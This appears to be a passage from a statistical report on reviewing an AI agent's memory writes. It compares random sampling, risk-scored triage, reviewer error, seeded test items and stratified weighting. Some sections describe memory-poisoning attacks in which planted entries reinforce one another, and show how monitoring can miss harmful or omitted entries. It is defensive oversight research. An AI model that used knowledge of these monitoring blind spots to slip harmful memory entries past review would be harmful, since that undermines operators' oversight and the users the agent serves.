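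The bad entries had begun to support one another, so removing one had little effect and none stood out. These entries were planted, but ordinary errors could cause the same problem if an agent repeated one misunderstanding many times. Random sampling is well suited to detecting this. If a quarter of the entries are bad and reviewers can recognise them, a random draw of 11 entries has a 96% chance of including at least one. Reviewers who found such a high rate should consider repairing the whole store rather than individual entries. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version or cleaning the entire memory at that point.

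### Gradual drift

An entry can also become wrong through a series of small changes. Suppose the agent records that a client prefers email for invoices. A later update shortens this to "prefers email", and another turns it into "do not telephone". Each version resembles the one before it, so a risk score that measures the size of a change would rate every edit as low risk. Pan and colleagues use the term "memory drift" for a different problem, a change in an agent's actions caused by a misleading memory.

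A random sample of edits can miss the problem too if reviewers compare each edit only with the previous version. For example, if each rewrite has a 2% chance of changing an entry's meaning and no later rewrite corrects it, an entry has a 33% chance of being wrong after 20 rewrites. These reviewers would correctly report that 2% of edits introduced an error, even though a third of the entries rewritten 20 times no longer matched what users had said.

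To find such errors, reviewers need to compare the current entry with the original conversation. Each review then covers an entry's history, so the operator has to keep old versions and links to their sources. Otherwise a reviewer may see the current instruction "do not telephone" but have no way to discover that the client was talking about invoices.

Both approaches can miss entries that become outdated without an edit. If the persistent cough that ChatGPT recorded as a lasting trait clears up and the user never mentions it again, the agent makes no new write to score or sample. Reviewers could find the outdated entry by sampling the store's current entries and asking users whether each one is still true.

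### Information the agent did not save

If a user mentions a nut allergy and the agent fails to record it, there is no write to score or sample, so even reviewing all 10,000 writes would not reveal the mistake.

Omissions may nevertheless be among the most common errors. In tests of TrustMem, omissions were almost 60 times as common as corrupted facts. The ratio will differ for other systems, but an operator who reviewed only what TrustMem had stored would have missed its most common type of error.

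An agent can fail to update an old memory as well as fail to save a new fact. HaluMem (Chen et al.) counts outdated entries that a system failed to refresh as a separate type of error. It can detect them because its answer key pairs each old memory with the new version that should replace it. An operator has no such key for real conversations, so a reviewer has to read what the user said in each session, decide what the agent should have saved, and compare that with the store.

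The operator must draw these sessions from a list of all sessions. If reviewers instead draw writes at random and open the sessions they came from, sessions with many writes will be overrepresented, and sessions in which the agent saved nothing, which may contain the worst omissions, will never be selected.

With the budget in the invented week, reviewers can read about 30 of the 1,000 sessions in full. If they find a serious omission in three, the estimated rate is 10%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 27%. If they find none, the one-sided 95% upper bound is still 9.5%. These estimates are much less precise than those from reviewing 300 individual writes, but reviewing individual writes cannot reveal omissions at all.

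Risk targeting could also select sessions for review. A program could flag long conversations that led to no writes, or messages in which the user asked the agent to remember something. The second signal would have limited reach. Explicit requests accounted for fewer than 5% of the ChatGPT entries in both sets of donated records, so most of what an agent ought to save will probably come up in passing.

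Automatic filters can cause omissions by blocking correct writes, so the operator should log rejected writes and sample those too. Otherwise a filter could appear to improve the store, because fewer of the remaining entries are wrong, while blocking facts the agent needs.

### Choosing the unit of review

Reviewers can find more kinds of error in larger units, but they can examine fewer units in the same time. For each problem in the invented week, the table gives the chance that random selection exposes one instance. These chances hold if 300 single writes take as long to review as 150 linked groups or 30 whole sessions, and if reviewers recognise any problem they can see.

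| Problem (invented example) | 300 single writes | 150 linked groups | 30 whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful record | 3% | At least 1.5% | 3% |
| Three records from different sessions, harmful only together | 0.003% | 4.4% | 0.002% |
| An important fact missing from one session | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The 4.4% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the software brings up all three records whenever reviewers draw any one of them. The table also shows that reviewing whole sessions is better than reviewing single writes for finding omissions, but no better for finding combinations spread over several conversations. None of the chances is high, so an operator worried about one particular kind of attack would do better to target it, if there is a usable signal.

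No published study appears to have given human reviewers both a random sample and a risk-ranked list from the same agent's memory and compared what they found. Two automated experiments come closest. In one, Tan and colleagues compared their targeted deletion with deleting the same number of memories at random. Random deletion left attack success rates between 49% and 87%, roughly where they had started, while targeted deletion reduced them to 10% or less. But the targeted method used harmful events that someone had already observed, which gave it more information than is available for scoring an entry's risk when the agent first writes it.

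Pan and colleagues compared random ranking with risk scores on three benchmarks, allowing each method to flag 10% of the harmless memories. Random ranking found 10% of the harmful ones. The best general-purpose language model found 33% to 56%, depending on the benchmark and the agent, and their specially trained model found 48% to 73%. At these rates, the trained model would find about 10 to 15 of the 20 harmful writes in the invented week, while random ranking would find two. The trained model would also flag almost 1,000 harmless writes, more than three times what reviewers could check, so it would find fewer harmful writes within the actual budget.

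These results favour risk targeting for catching harmful writes, though by a smaller margin than the invented score's 16 against 0.6. It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain in practice, because neither experiment included human reviewers, who might approve harmful writes that the score correctly flagged.

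## How do reviewers' own mistakes change the comparison?

A harmful write stays in the agent's memory if a reviewer mistakenly approves it. *Reviewer sensitivity* ($Se$) is the chance that a reviewer who examines a bad write recognises it as bad. *Specificity* ($Sp$) is the chance that a reviewer who examines a good write approves it. The sampling calculations so far have used 100% for both. Suppose that reviewers in the invented week have a sensitivity of 80% for harmful writes and a specificity of 99%. These figures are also invented, because no published study appears to have measured either one for people reviewing agent memory.

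### What the verdicts add up to

If a share $p$ of the reviewed writes is harmful, the share that reviewers reject as harmful is

$$p^* = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp).$$

The first term counts correct rejections and the second counts false alarms. When $p$ is 0.2%, false alarms outnumber correct rejections because so many of the writes are harmless.

| 300 reviews (invented example) | Harmful writes examined | Correct rejections | False alarms | Share of rejections that are correct |
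|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 14% |
| Flagged writes | 16 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 82% |

Reviewers of the random sample would reject about 1.2% of the writes, nearly six times the true rate of harmful writes. Reviewers of the flagged writes would reject about 16, the same as the number of harmful writes flagged, but only because they would approve about three harmful writes and reject about as many harmless ones. With these mistakes, triage would stop 64% of the week's harmful writes instead of 80%.

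The table probably overstates how well triage performs, because harmless writes that a risk score flags tend to look suspicious, and reviewers may well reject more than 1% of them. At a specificity of 95%, there would be 14 false alarms in the flagged queue, and only about half of the rejections would be correct.

A reviewer can get the total right while mislabelling many individual items. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested language models as annotators of hate speech. One of them, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the true share, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. More often the errors don't cancel out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Without an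 independent answer key, nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from missed errors and how much from false alarms.

### Clean samples and acceptance plans

Missed writes weaken the upper bound from a clean sample. Suppose for the moment that there are no false alarms. Each random draw then leads to a rejection with probability $p\,Se$, so the bound solves $(1-p\,Se)^n=0.05$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,Se}.$$

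If 300 reviews find no harmful writes, the upper bound on the rate of harmful writes rises from 1% with perfect reviewers to 1.25% at 80% sensitivity and 2% at 50%. At 80% sensitivity, 300 reviews give the same bound as 240 perfect ones. The average wait to catch a source that produces one harmful write a week grows in the same proportion, from 33 weeks to 42.

False alarms do more damage to a zero-tolerance rule. The acceptance formula from factory inspection still works if $p^*$ takes the place of $p$. For the plan that reviews 300 writes and tolerates no rejections, the chances of accepting the week become:

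| Harmful writes among 10,000 (invented example) | Perfect reviewers | Sensitivity 80%, no false alarms | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 20 | 54% | 62% | 3% |
| 100 | 5% | 9% | 0.4% |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the plan would reject 95% of weeks that contained no harmful writes. Allowing a few rejected writes does not make the plan workable. If it allowed up to six, it would accept about 94% of weeks like the invented one, but also about 71% of weeks with 100 harmful writes.

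The better remedy is to check every rejected write a second time, more thoroughly. A random sample of 300 produces only three or four rejections, so this adds little work, and it brings the plan's results most of the way from the last column to the one before it. The second check cannot recover harmful writes that the first reviewer approved, and it can lose others by wrongly overturning correct rejections. If the second reviewer recognised only 80% of the harmful writes that the first had caught, the combined sensitivity would be 64%.

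### Correcting the estimated rate

An operator who knows $Se$ and $Sp$ can solve the observed-rate formula for the true rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat p^* + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) proposed this correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It works well for common errors. If reviewers were equally good at recognising ordinary errors, they would reject about 16.8% of a random sample, and the correction would bring the estimate back to 20%. The margin of error would grow from 4.5 percentage points to 5.4.

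For harmful writes the same formula is nearly useless at this sample size. Three rejections in 300 give an estimate of exactly zero. Four give 0.42%, or 42 harmful writes in the week, and two give minus 0.42%. About a third of samples from the invented week would produce a negative estimate. The standard error is

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}} \approx 0.78 \text{ percentage points},$$

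almost four times the rate that the operator is trying to measure.

Even that assumes the operator knows the specificity exactly. At low prevalence, the correction subtracts one small number from another of similar size, so a slight error in either can change the estimate greatly. With an observed rejection rate of 1.16%, the estimate is 20 harmful writes if specificity is 99%, 83 if it is 99.5%, and negative if it is 98.5%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the estimator as it is often used because it frequently yields negative values and treats the test's accuracy as known.

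Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) show the problem with real data in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given correct negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gave an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By their variance formula, about four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 32 people.

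### Do people miss more when harmful writes are rare?

Sensitivity may also depend on how common bad writes are in the queue. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

The most relevant test for professionals took place in a breast-screening clinic. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, so that half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic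 were found by all six readers. The radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, so the setting changed along with the prevalence, but the researchers argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. (Caruso and colleagues call that ability "sensitivity", which is different from the $Se$ used here.) The asymmetry of the results suggests that small studies with large effects are overrepresented, so the true average effect is probably smaller.

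The reluctance was also stronger in experiments that told people after every item whether they had been right. Reviewers of memory writes would rarely learn that so quickly. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people widen a category as clear examples of it become scarce. If that happened here, a reviewer who had seen only harmless notes all week might start to reject borderline ones, which would increase false alarms in a random sample without increasing misses.

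All of this concerns images, and the evidence on text is thin. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that people could become worse at distinguishing phishing emails from legitimate ones when phishing was rare, though detection was near chance in all their experiments. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate earlier reports of the effect using real emails and found no significant difference in miss rates between groups who saw 1%, 3%, 5% and 20% phishing. Participants in the 1% group saw very few phishing emails, so the null result doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

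In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. The study compared visible and silent defects, not common and rare ones, but it still matters for memory review because a false entry usually triggers no visible failure. In earlier interviews by the same team, some people said they checked less after an AI system had done well several times. A random queue of harmless writes would teach reviewers roughly the same habit.

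The low-prevalence effect is therefore plausible for memory writes, but its size is unknown. Suppose it were as large as in the breast clinic, with a sensitivity of 70% for the random sample and 88% for the flagged writes. This assumption favors triage, because only 5.3% of flagged writes are harmful, compared with 50% in the radiologists' second session. Reviewers would catch 14 harmful writes through triage and 0.4 through random sampling, compared with 16 and 0.6 if they made no mistakes. Triage catches far more harmful writes even without the effect, so the effect hardly matters for that comparison.

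It matters more for measurement. An operator who measured 88% sensitivity in the flagged queue and applied it to a clean random sample would report an upper bound of 1.1% instead of the correct 1.4%.

Raising the overall prevalence may not help with unusual attacks either. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an Association for Psychological Science article, reports data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A kind of attack that reached the flagged queue once every three months would be one write in 3,900, however many of the others were harmful.

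### Measuring sensitivity with seeded test items

To find out how much reviewers miss, an operator can add known harmful writes to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports already test screeners this way. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe software that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test.

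A useful estimate of reviewers' catch rate takes many test items. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for reviewers who catch 80% of the test items.

| Seeded harmful writes (invented example) | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Share of one week's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% | 17% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 33% |

Reducing the margin to five points would take about 246 seeded items, most of a week's reviews, so fifty seems a reasonable compromise. A cautious operator would use the lower limit of 66% in the formula for a clean sample, which raises the bound for 300 reviews from 1.25% to about 1.5%. Seeding five items a week for ten weeks would use less than 2% of the review budget, but this works only if the reviewers and the kinds of write stay much the same over that time.

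Adding test items may also make reviewers more alert, which would change the sensitivity being measured. Five test items a week would raise the share of harmful writes in a random queue from 0.2% to almost 2%. Becker and colleagues found such an effect when 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 test displays that always contained a T improved detection in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. An operator who keeps adding test items gets this benefit as well as the measurement, but cannot assume that the measured sensitivity will last if the test items stop.

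In a further experiment with two targets, the improvement depended on how often the test displays contained the matching target. The sensitivity estimate has the same weakness, because it applies only to harmful writes that resemble the seeded ones. If reviewers caught 80% of the kind the operator seeded but only 20% of another kind, and real attacks were split evenly between the two, sensitivity would be 50% and the bound 2%. Litvak (2026) faced the same problem in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, and all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. It is unknown whether real errors are distributed in the same way as the planted ones.

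Reviewers who open the original conversation will notice if there isn't one, so each test write also needs a believable session behind it, much as Evans and colleagues' mammograms needed fictitious names and medical histories. The operator must make sure that the agent never stores a test write, even if a reviewer approves it.

Specificity is harder to measure this way. One false alarm in 100 harmless test items is compatible with a specificity from 94.6% to almost 100%, far too wide a range for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Rechecking the rejected writes takes less work as a way to deal with false alarms.

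### More reviews or more careful ones

The bound from a clean sample depends on $n\,Se$, so an operator can improve it by reviewing more writes or by reviewing them better. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this trade-off for an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of defective briefs when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine, with 25 defective briefs tested at each level. If lookups were the only work involved, 900 of them would be equivalent to 288 perfect reviews when spread over 900 briefs, but only 100 when concentrated on 100 briefs. People reviewing memory writes also have to read the conversation each time, which reduces the advantage of quick checks, and a quick check may never reveal some kinds of harm.

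Double review shows the same pattern. If two reviewers made independent mistakes and either could reject a write, their joint sensitivity would be 96%. But a budget of 300 reviews would then cover only 150 random writes, equivalent to 144 perfect reviews, compared with 240 under single review.

Reviewing flagged writes more carefully would help more than reviewing additional unflagged ones. Another 300 reviews spread over the unflagged writes would cover an average of 0.12 harmful writes, while raising reviewers' sensitivity from 80% to 90% in the existing queue would catch 1.6 more. Reviewing the top 150 flagged writes twice would catch more than reviewing all 300 once if at least 14 of the 16 harmful writes were among those 150.

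Reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, and a majority vote can make things worse. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from students who knew that only 10% of the blood-cell images showed cancer. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous images. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is usually wrong too. Letting any single reviewer reject a write avoids this problem, but with two reviewers it nearly doubles the number of false alarms.

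## How can one budget both catch bad writes and measure what was missed?

Reviewing only the 300 flagged writes catches 16 harmful ones in the invented week but leaves the other 9,700 unmeasured. A uniform random sample measures the whole week but catches only 0.6 harmful writes on average. The operator can also split the budget between the two methods, as long as the later calculation accounts for some writes being more likely to be reviewed than others. The figures below again assume that reviewers recognise every harmful write they examine.

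### Why the flagged writes are not enough

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that verdicts on flagged items alone cannot put a useful limit on how many items a filter missed. Their proof compares two situations that produce the same verdicts. In the invented week, four of the 9,700 unflagged writes are harmful. Another week could have the same flagged writes, but with all 9,700 unflagged writes harmful. Reviewers would record identical verdicts in both weeks, so any upper bound calculated from those verdicts would be the same for both, and it would have to be at least 9,700 to hold in the second week. From the verdicts alone, the score's recall could be anything from 0.2% to 100%.

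Nobody would believe in the second week, but ruling it out takes information from outside the flagged group.

*Selective labels* are verdicts that exist only for cases someone chose to examine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up for trial, so the records used to build a risk score lack those outcomes.

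In medicine the same problem is called *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a worked example with 500 hypothetical patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and about 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

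If an operator reviews only flagged writes, the flagging will appear to catch every bad write, just as a scan would appear to detect every cancer if no patient with a normal scan had a biopsy.

Selective labels also make it hard to replace a risk score. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve. Suppose a new score flags 300 writes, 200 of which the old score also flagged. Reviewers have verdicts on those 200 but not on the other 100, where the new score may be better. Counting only the known harmful writes would therefore favour the old score.

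### How retraining can reinforce a blind spot

An operator will want to use reviewers' verdicts to improve the score. But if the four missed writes all came from a calendar tool, the verdicts include no examples of harmful calendar writes. The problem is worse if the operator labels every unflagged write as harmless in the training data, because the four missed writes then train the score to ignore others like them.

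*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) analyses a similar loop, in which software keeps sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. In the paper's model, residents' crime reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. Users' complaints about an agent would probably help in the same limited way.

Reviewers' verdicts can seem to confirm a mistaken allocation of reviews. Suppose web pages and calendar invitations lead to equal numbers of writes, which are equally likely to be harmful, but last month reviewers happened to find three harmful writes from web pages and one from an invitation. If the operator now gives web pages three-quarters of the reviews, reviewers will find about three times as many harmful writes from web pages as from invitations, because they will check three times as many.

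A risk score trained on verdicts from cases that were not randomly sampled can even rank other cases in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) whether a patient would need a stent or bypass. They could train only on patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive test that reveals blocked arteries. Among these patients, the models ranked someone who needed treatment above someone who did not in 74% to 77% of pairs. Among untested patients, they ranked someone who later had a serious cardiac event above someone who did not in only 38% to 48% of pairs, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

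Part of that drop may come from the different outcome, since nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries. Schubert and colleagues also offer a convincing explanation. Doctors test some patients with a normal-looking ECG because of symptoms or blood results that the model never receives, so a normal ECG goes with a higher risk among tested patients than among patients in general. In their simulations, this misled even a model that estimated the risk among tested patients perfectly, so more data from tested patients would not help.

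The invented week could produce the same reversal. Suppose users complain about four plainly worded writes that the score did not flag, and two turn out to be harmful. Reviewers now have verdicts on 304 writes, in which about 5% of the suspicious-looking ones and 50% of the plain ones are harmful. A new score trained on these verdicts, without information about the complaints, would rate plain writes as riskier than suspicious-looking ones, although only 0.04% of the week's plain writes are harmful.

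### Sampling the unflagged remainder

Lawyers address this problem in electronic discovery, the search of large document collections for evidence. Software helps select the documents that lawyers review, and the lawyers then draw a random sample from the unreviewed ones to estimate *elusion*. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In the invented week, elusion is 4 out of 9,700, or 0.04%.

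Suppose the operator finds the money for a second 300 reviews, spends them on a random sample of the unflagged remainder, and reviewers find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, fewer than 1% of the 9,700 writes are harmful, which still allows about 97. (The exact calculation for a finite list gives 94.) With 16 harmful writes among the flagged ones, the lowest recall compatible with the sample is

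$$\frac{16}{16+97} \approx 14\%.$$

An operator could thus truthfully report that fewer than 1% of unflagged writes were harmful even though the score missed six of every seven harmful writes. The report should also give the recall bound, because when there are very many unflagged writes, a low rate of harm can still mean many missed writes.

To certify a recall of at least 50%, the sample has to rule out 17 or more missed writes. If 17 were present, a random sample of $n$ would miss them all with a probability of about $(1-n/9{,}700)^{17}$. Setting this to 5% gives

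$$n = 9{,}700\left(1-0.05^{1/17}\right) \approx 1{,}570,$$

or more than five weeks' budget. Even then the operator might not get the certificate. Four harmful writes really are in the remainder, so a sample of 1,570 has only about a 49% chance of being clean. If it contained one of them, the guaranteed recall would fall to about 37%.

Choosing the writes more cleverly would not solve this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of reviews for every valid procedure, including those that choose each item based on earlier verdicts. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence and at least a 95% chance of getting the certificate when no bad writes went unflagged. Reviewers must then examine an average of at least $0.9 \times 9{,}700/17$, or about 514, unflagged writes. A uniform sample needs about three times that minimum, so there is some room for improvement, but no method can give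 this guarantee within a budget of 300. Operators who want a stronger claim have to review more writes, combine several weeks, or assume something about where the missed writes are.

The sample size also has to suit the rate being estimated. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among e-discovery practitioners on samples of 2,399 documents, enough for a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percentage points of the unflagged remainder is 194 writes, which is too wide a margin for counting four missed writes. But if a sample of 2,399 contained no bad writes, the exact upper bound would be ten missed writes, which would put recall at no less than about 62%.

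This kind of sample is valid only for a score and threshold that the operator fixed before seeing the verdicts. Some e-discovery teams stop if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and draw another. Lewis and colleagues object that this biases the result in the same way as redrawing samples until one is clean. The operator can train a new score on the missed writes a sample uncovers, but then needs fresh draws to certify it.

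### Dividing 300 reviews

The two calculations so far used 600 or more reviews. With 300, reviewers can only sample the unflagged writes by skipping some flagged ones.

*Stratified sampling* divides a list into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ writes and reviewers find a share $\hat p_h$ of its sample to be harmful, the estimate for the whole week is

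$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h.$$

Multiplying by $N_h/N$ keeps the flagged group from dominating the estimate. Its 5.3% rate gets a weight of only 3% because the group contains 3% of the writes.

*Neyman allocation* divides $n$ reviews between the groups in the way that makes this estimate most precise:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_hS_h}{\sum_k N_kS_k}, \qquad S_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

$S_h$ is the standard deviation within a group, counting each harmful write as 1 and each harmless write as 0. A group gets more reviews if it is larger or has a more even mix of harmful and harmless writes. In the invented week, $N_hS_h$ is about $300\times0.225=67$ for the flagged writes and $9{,}700\times0.0203=197$ for the rest. The flagged writes therefore get 76 reviews, about a quarter of the budget, and the rest get 224.

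This split reduces the standard error of the estimated number of harmful writes from about 25 with a uniform sample to about 15. A uniform sample would need around 850 reviews to match that. But a standard error of 15 is still large when the true number is 20, and reviewers catch only about four harmful writes instead of 16.

The formula is also hard to use in practice because it requires the rates that the operator is trying to measure. For this reason, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes Neyman allocation as generally infeasible for monitoring. An operator who wrongly assumes that the score catches every bad write would enter a rate of zero for the unflagged writes. The formula would then assign those writes no reviews, so the operator would not discover the mistake.

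The best split also depends on which kind of bad write the operator wants to measure. If ordinary errors are equally common in both groups, Neyman allocation gives the flagged writes only nine reviews. The 76–224 split would measure these errors only slightly less precisely than a uniform sample, with a margin of 5.1 percentage points instead of 4.5 around a 20% error rate.

A compromise is to review the highest-scoring writes and a random sample of the rest. The table assumes that the 16 harmful writes are spread evenly through the 300 flagged ones. If the score ranks harmful writes near the top of that group, the mixed splits catch more harmful writes than the table shows.

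| Highest-scoring writes reviewed (invented example) | Random draws from all other writes | Harmful writes caught on average | Most harmful writes among the others if the draws are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 16 | 9,700 |
| 270 | 30 | 14.4 | 923 |
| 200 | 100 | 10.8 | 287 |
| 0 | 300 | 0.6 | 97 |

The first random draws are the most valuable. Thirty of them reduce catches by 1.6 a week and are enough to rule out the possibility that a tenth of the other writes are harmful. Another 70 reduce catches by a further 3.6 and lower the upper bound on the harmful share by another factor of three.

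With 200 targeted reviews and 100 random ones, reviewers catch about 11 harmful writes, but a random sample with no harmful writes still leaves an upper bound of 287. The operator can lower this bound by keeping the same split each week and combining the results. After ten weeks with no harmful writes among 1,000 random draws, the bound would be about 29 a week, though the chance of such a run is less than 40% in this example. If reviewers instead find one harmful write in those draws, the bound is about 46 a week, and the operator has an example of what the score misses.

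### Weighting by the chance of selection

An operator who selects writes with many different probabilities can still obtain an unbiased total by *inverse-probability weighting*. If write $j$ had a probability $\pi_j$ of being reviewed, and $y_j$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of harmful writes is

$$\hat T = \sum_{j\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_j}{\pi_j}.$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. A harmful write with a 50% chance of review counts as two if reviewers draw it and as zero if they do not, so it counts as one on average. The average is also one for any other review probability above zero.

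In the compromise split, the 200 highest-scoring writes are certain to be reviewed, so each harmful one among them counts as one in the estimate. Each of the other writes has a 100 in 9,800 chance of review, so each harmful one that reviewers draw counts as 98. In about 91% of weeks, reviewers draw no harmful writes from this second group, and the estimate is around 11. In most of the remaining weeks they draw one, and the estimate is about 109. The long-run average is the correct 20, but no single week's estimate is close to that.

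The standard error for one week is about 30 harmful writes, slightly higher than the 25 of a uniform sample, because only 100 reviews go to the group of writes that contains almost half the harmful ones. But reviewers catch about 18 times as many harmful writes. Averaging over a year would reduce the standard error to about four harmful writes a week, if the rate stayed constant.

The method cannot account for writes that have no chance of review. Suppose the four bad writes that the score misses come from a calendar tool, and the operator has left that tool out of the random draw because its writes seem harmless. The estimate then averages 16 instead of 20. Collecting more weeks of data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number, which makes the error harder to notice.

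The operator can prevent this by giving every write a minimum chance of selection. A minimum of 1% uses about 100 reviews a week in the invented example and keeps any single write from counting as more than 100. The software has to record each write's probability when it makes the selection, since the operator may not be able to reconstruct it after the score has changed. Writes reviewed because of complaints have no known probability of being reviewed. Reviewers should still correct them, but the operator should leave them out of the weighted estimate unless the random draw also selected them.

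### Two purposes in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long faced the same problem. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the IRS's two separate audit programmes. One audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year, nearly line by line, to estimate the *tax gap*, the amount that taxpayers under-report. The other selects returns that a risk score rates as likely to need a large correction, to collect money.

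The IRS trains that risk score only on the random audits, which protects it from the feedback loop seen in predictive policing. The same rule would work poorly for memory writes. With 100 random draws a week, reviewers in the invented example would find about one harmful write every ten weeks, far too few to train a score. An operator would have to train on verdicts from flagged writes too, and correct for how those writes were selected. Henderson and colleagues found that adding non-random audits improved their models.

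They also tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Their method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, is a bandit algorithm, a type that balances choosing options that look profitable against trying options with little data. It first predicts the correction that an audit of each return would produce, and can select a few returns with the highest predictions outright. It then groups the remaining returns by predicted risk. For each remaining audit, it picks a group with a probability proportional to the group's average transformed risk, then picks a return from that group at random. One setting controls how strongly the transformation favours risky returns, and another sets a minimum probability for each group. Because the probabilities are known, inverse-probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the average correction.

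The test used random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population because their true results were known. Each year the algorithm could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year late. Henderson and colleagues repeated the simulation 20 times. The table shows the money recovered over the whole period, the estimate's average error (its bias), and how much the estimate varied between repetitions.

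| Selection method | Revenue | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only, model-based estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest predictions, estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest-revenue setting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
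| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

The confidence intervals for revenue overlap for all the methods except purely random audits, so the evidence does not show which of the targeted methods collects most. It does show that adding some randomness to a targeted programme cost little. The simple split in the third row collected about as much as the bandit method, and the bandit's advantage was a steadier estimate. Even its steadier setting had a standard deviation 1.7 times that of a fully random sample. (Henderson and colleagues describe this as 1.7 times the variance, but the variance would be about 2.8 times as large.)

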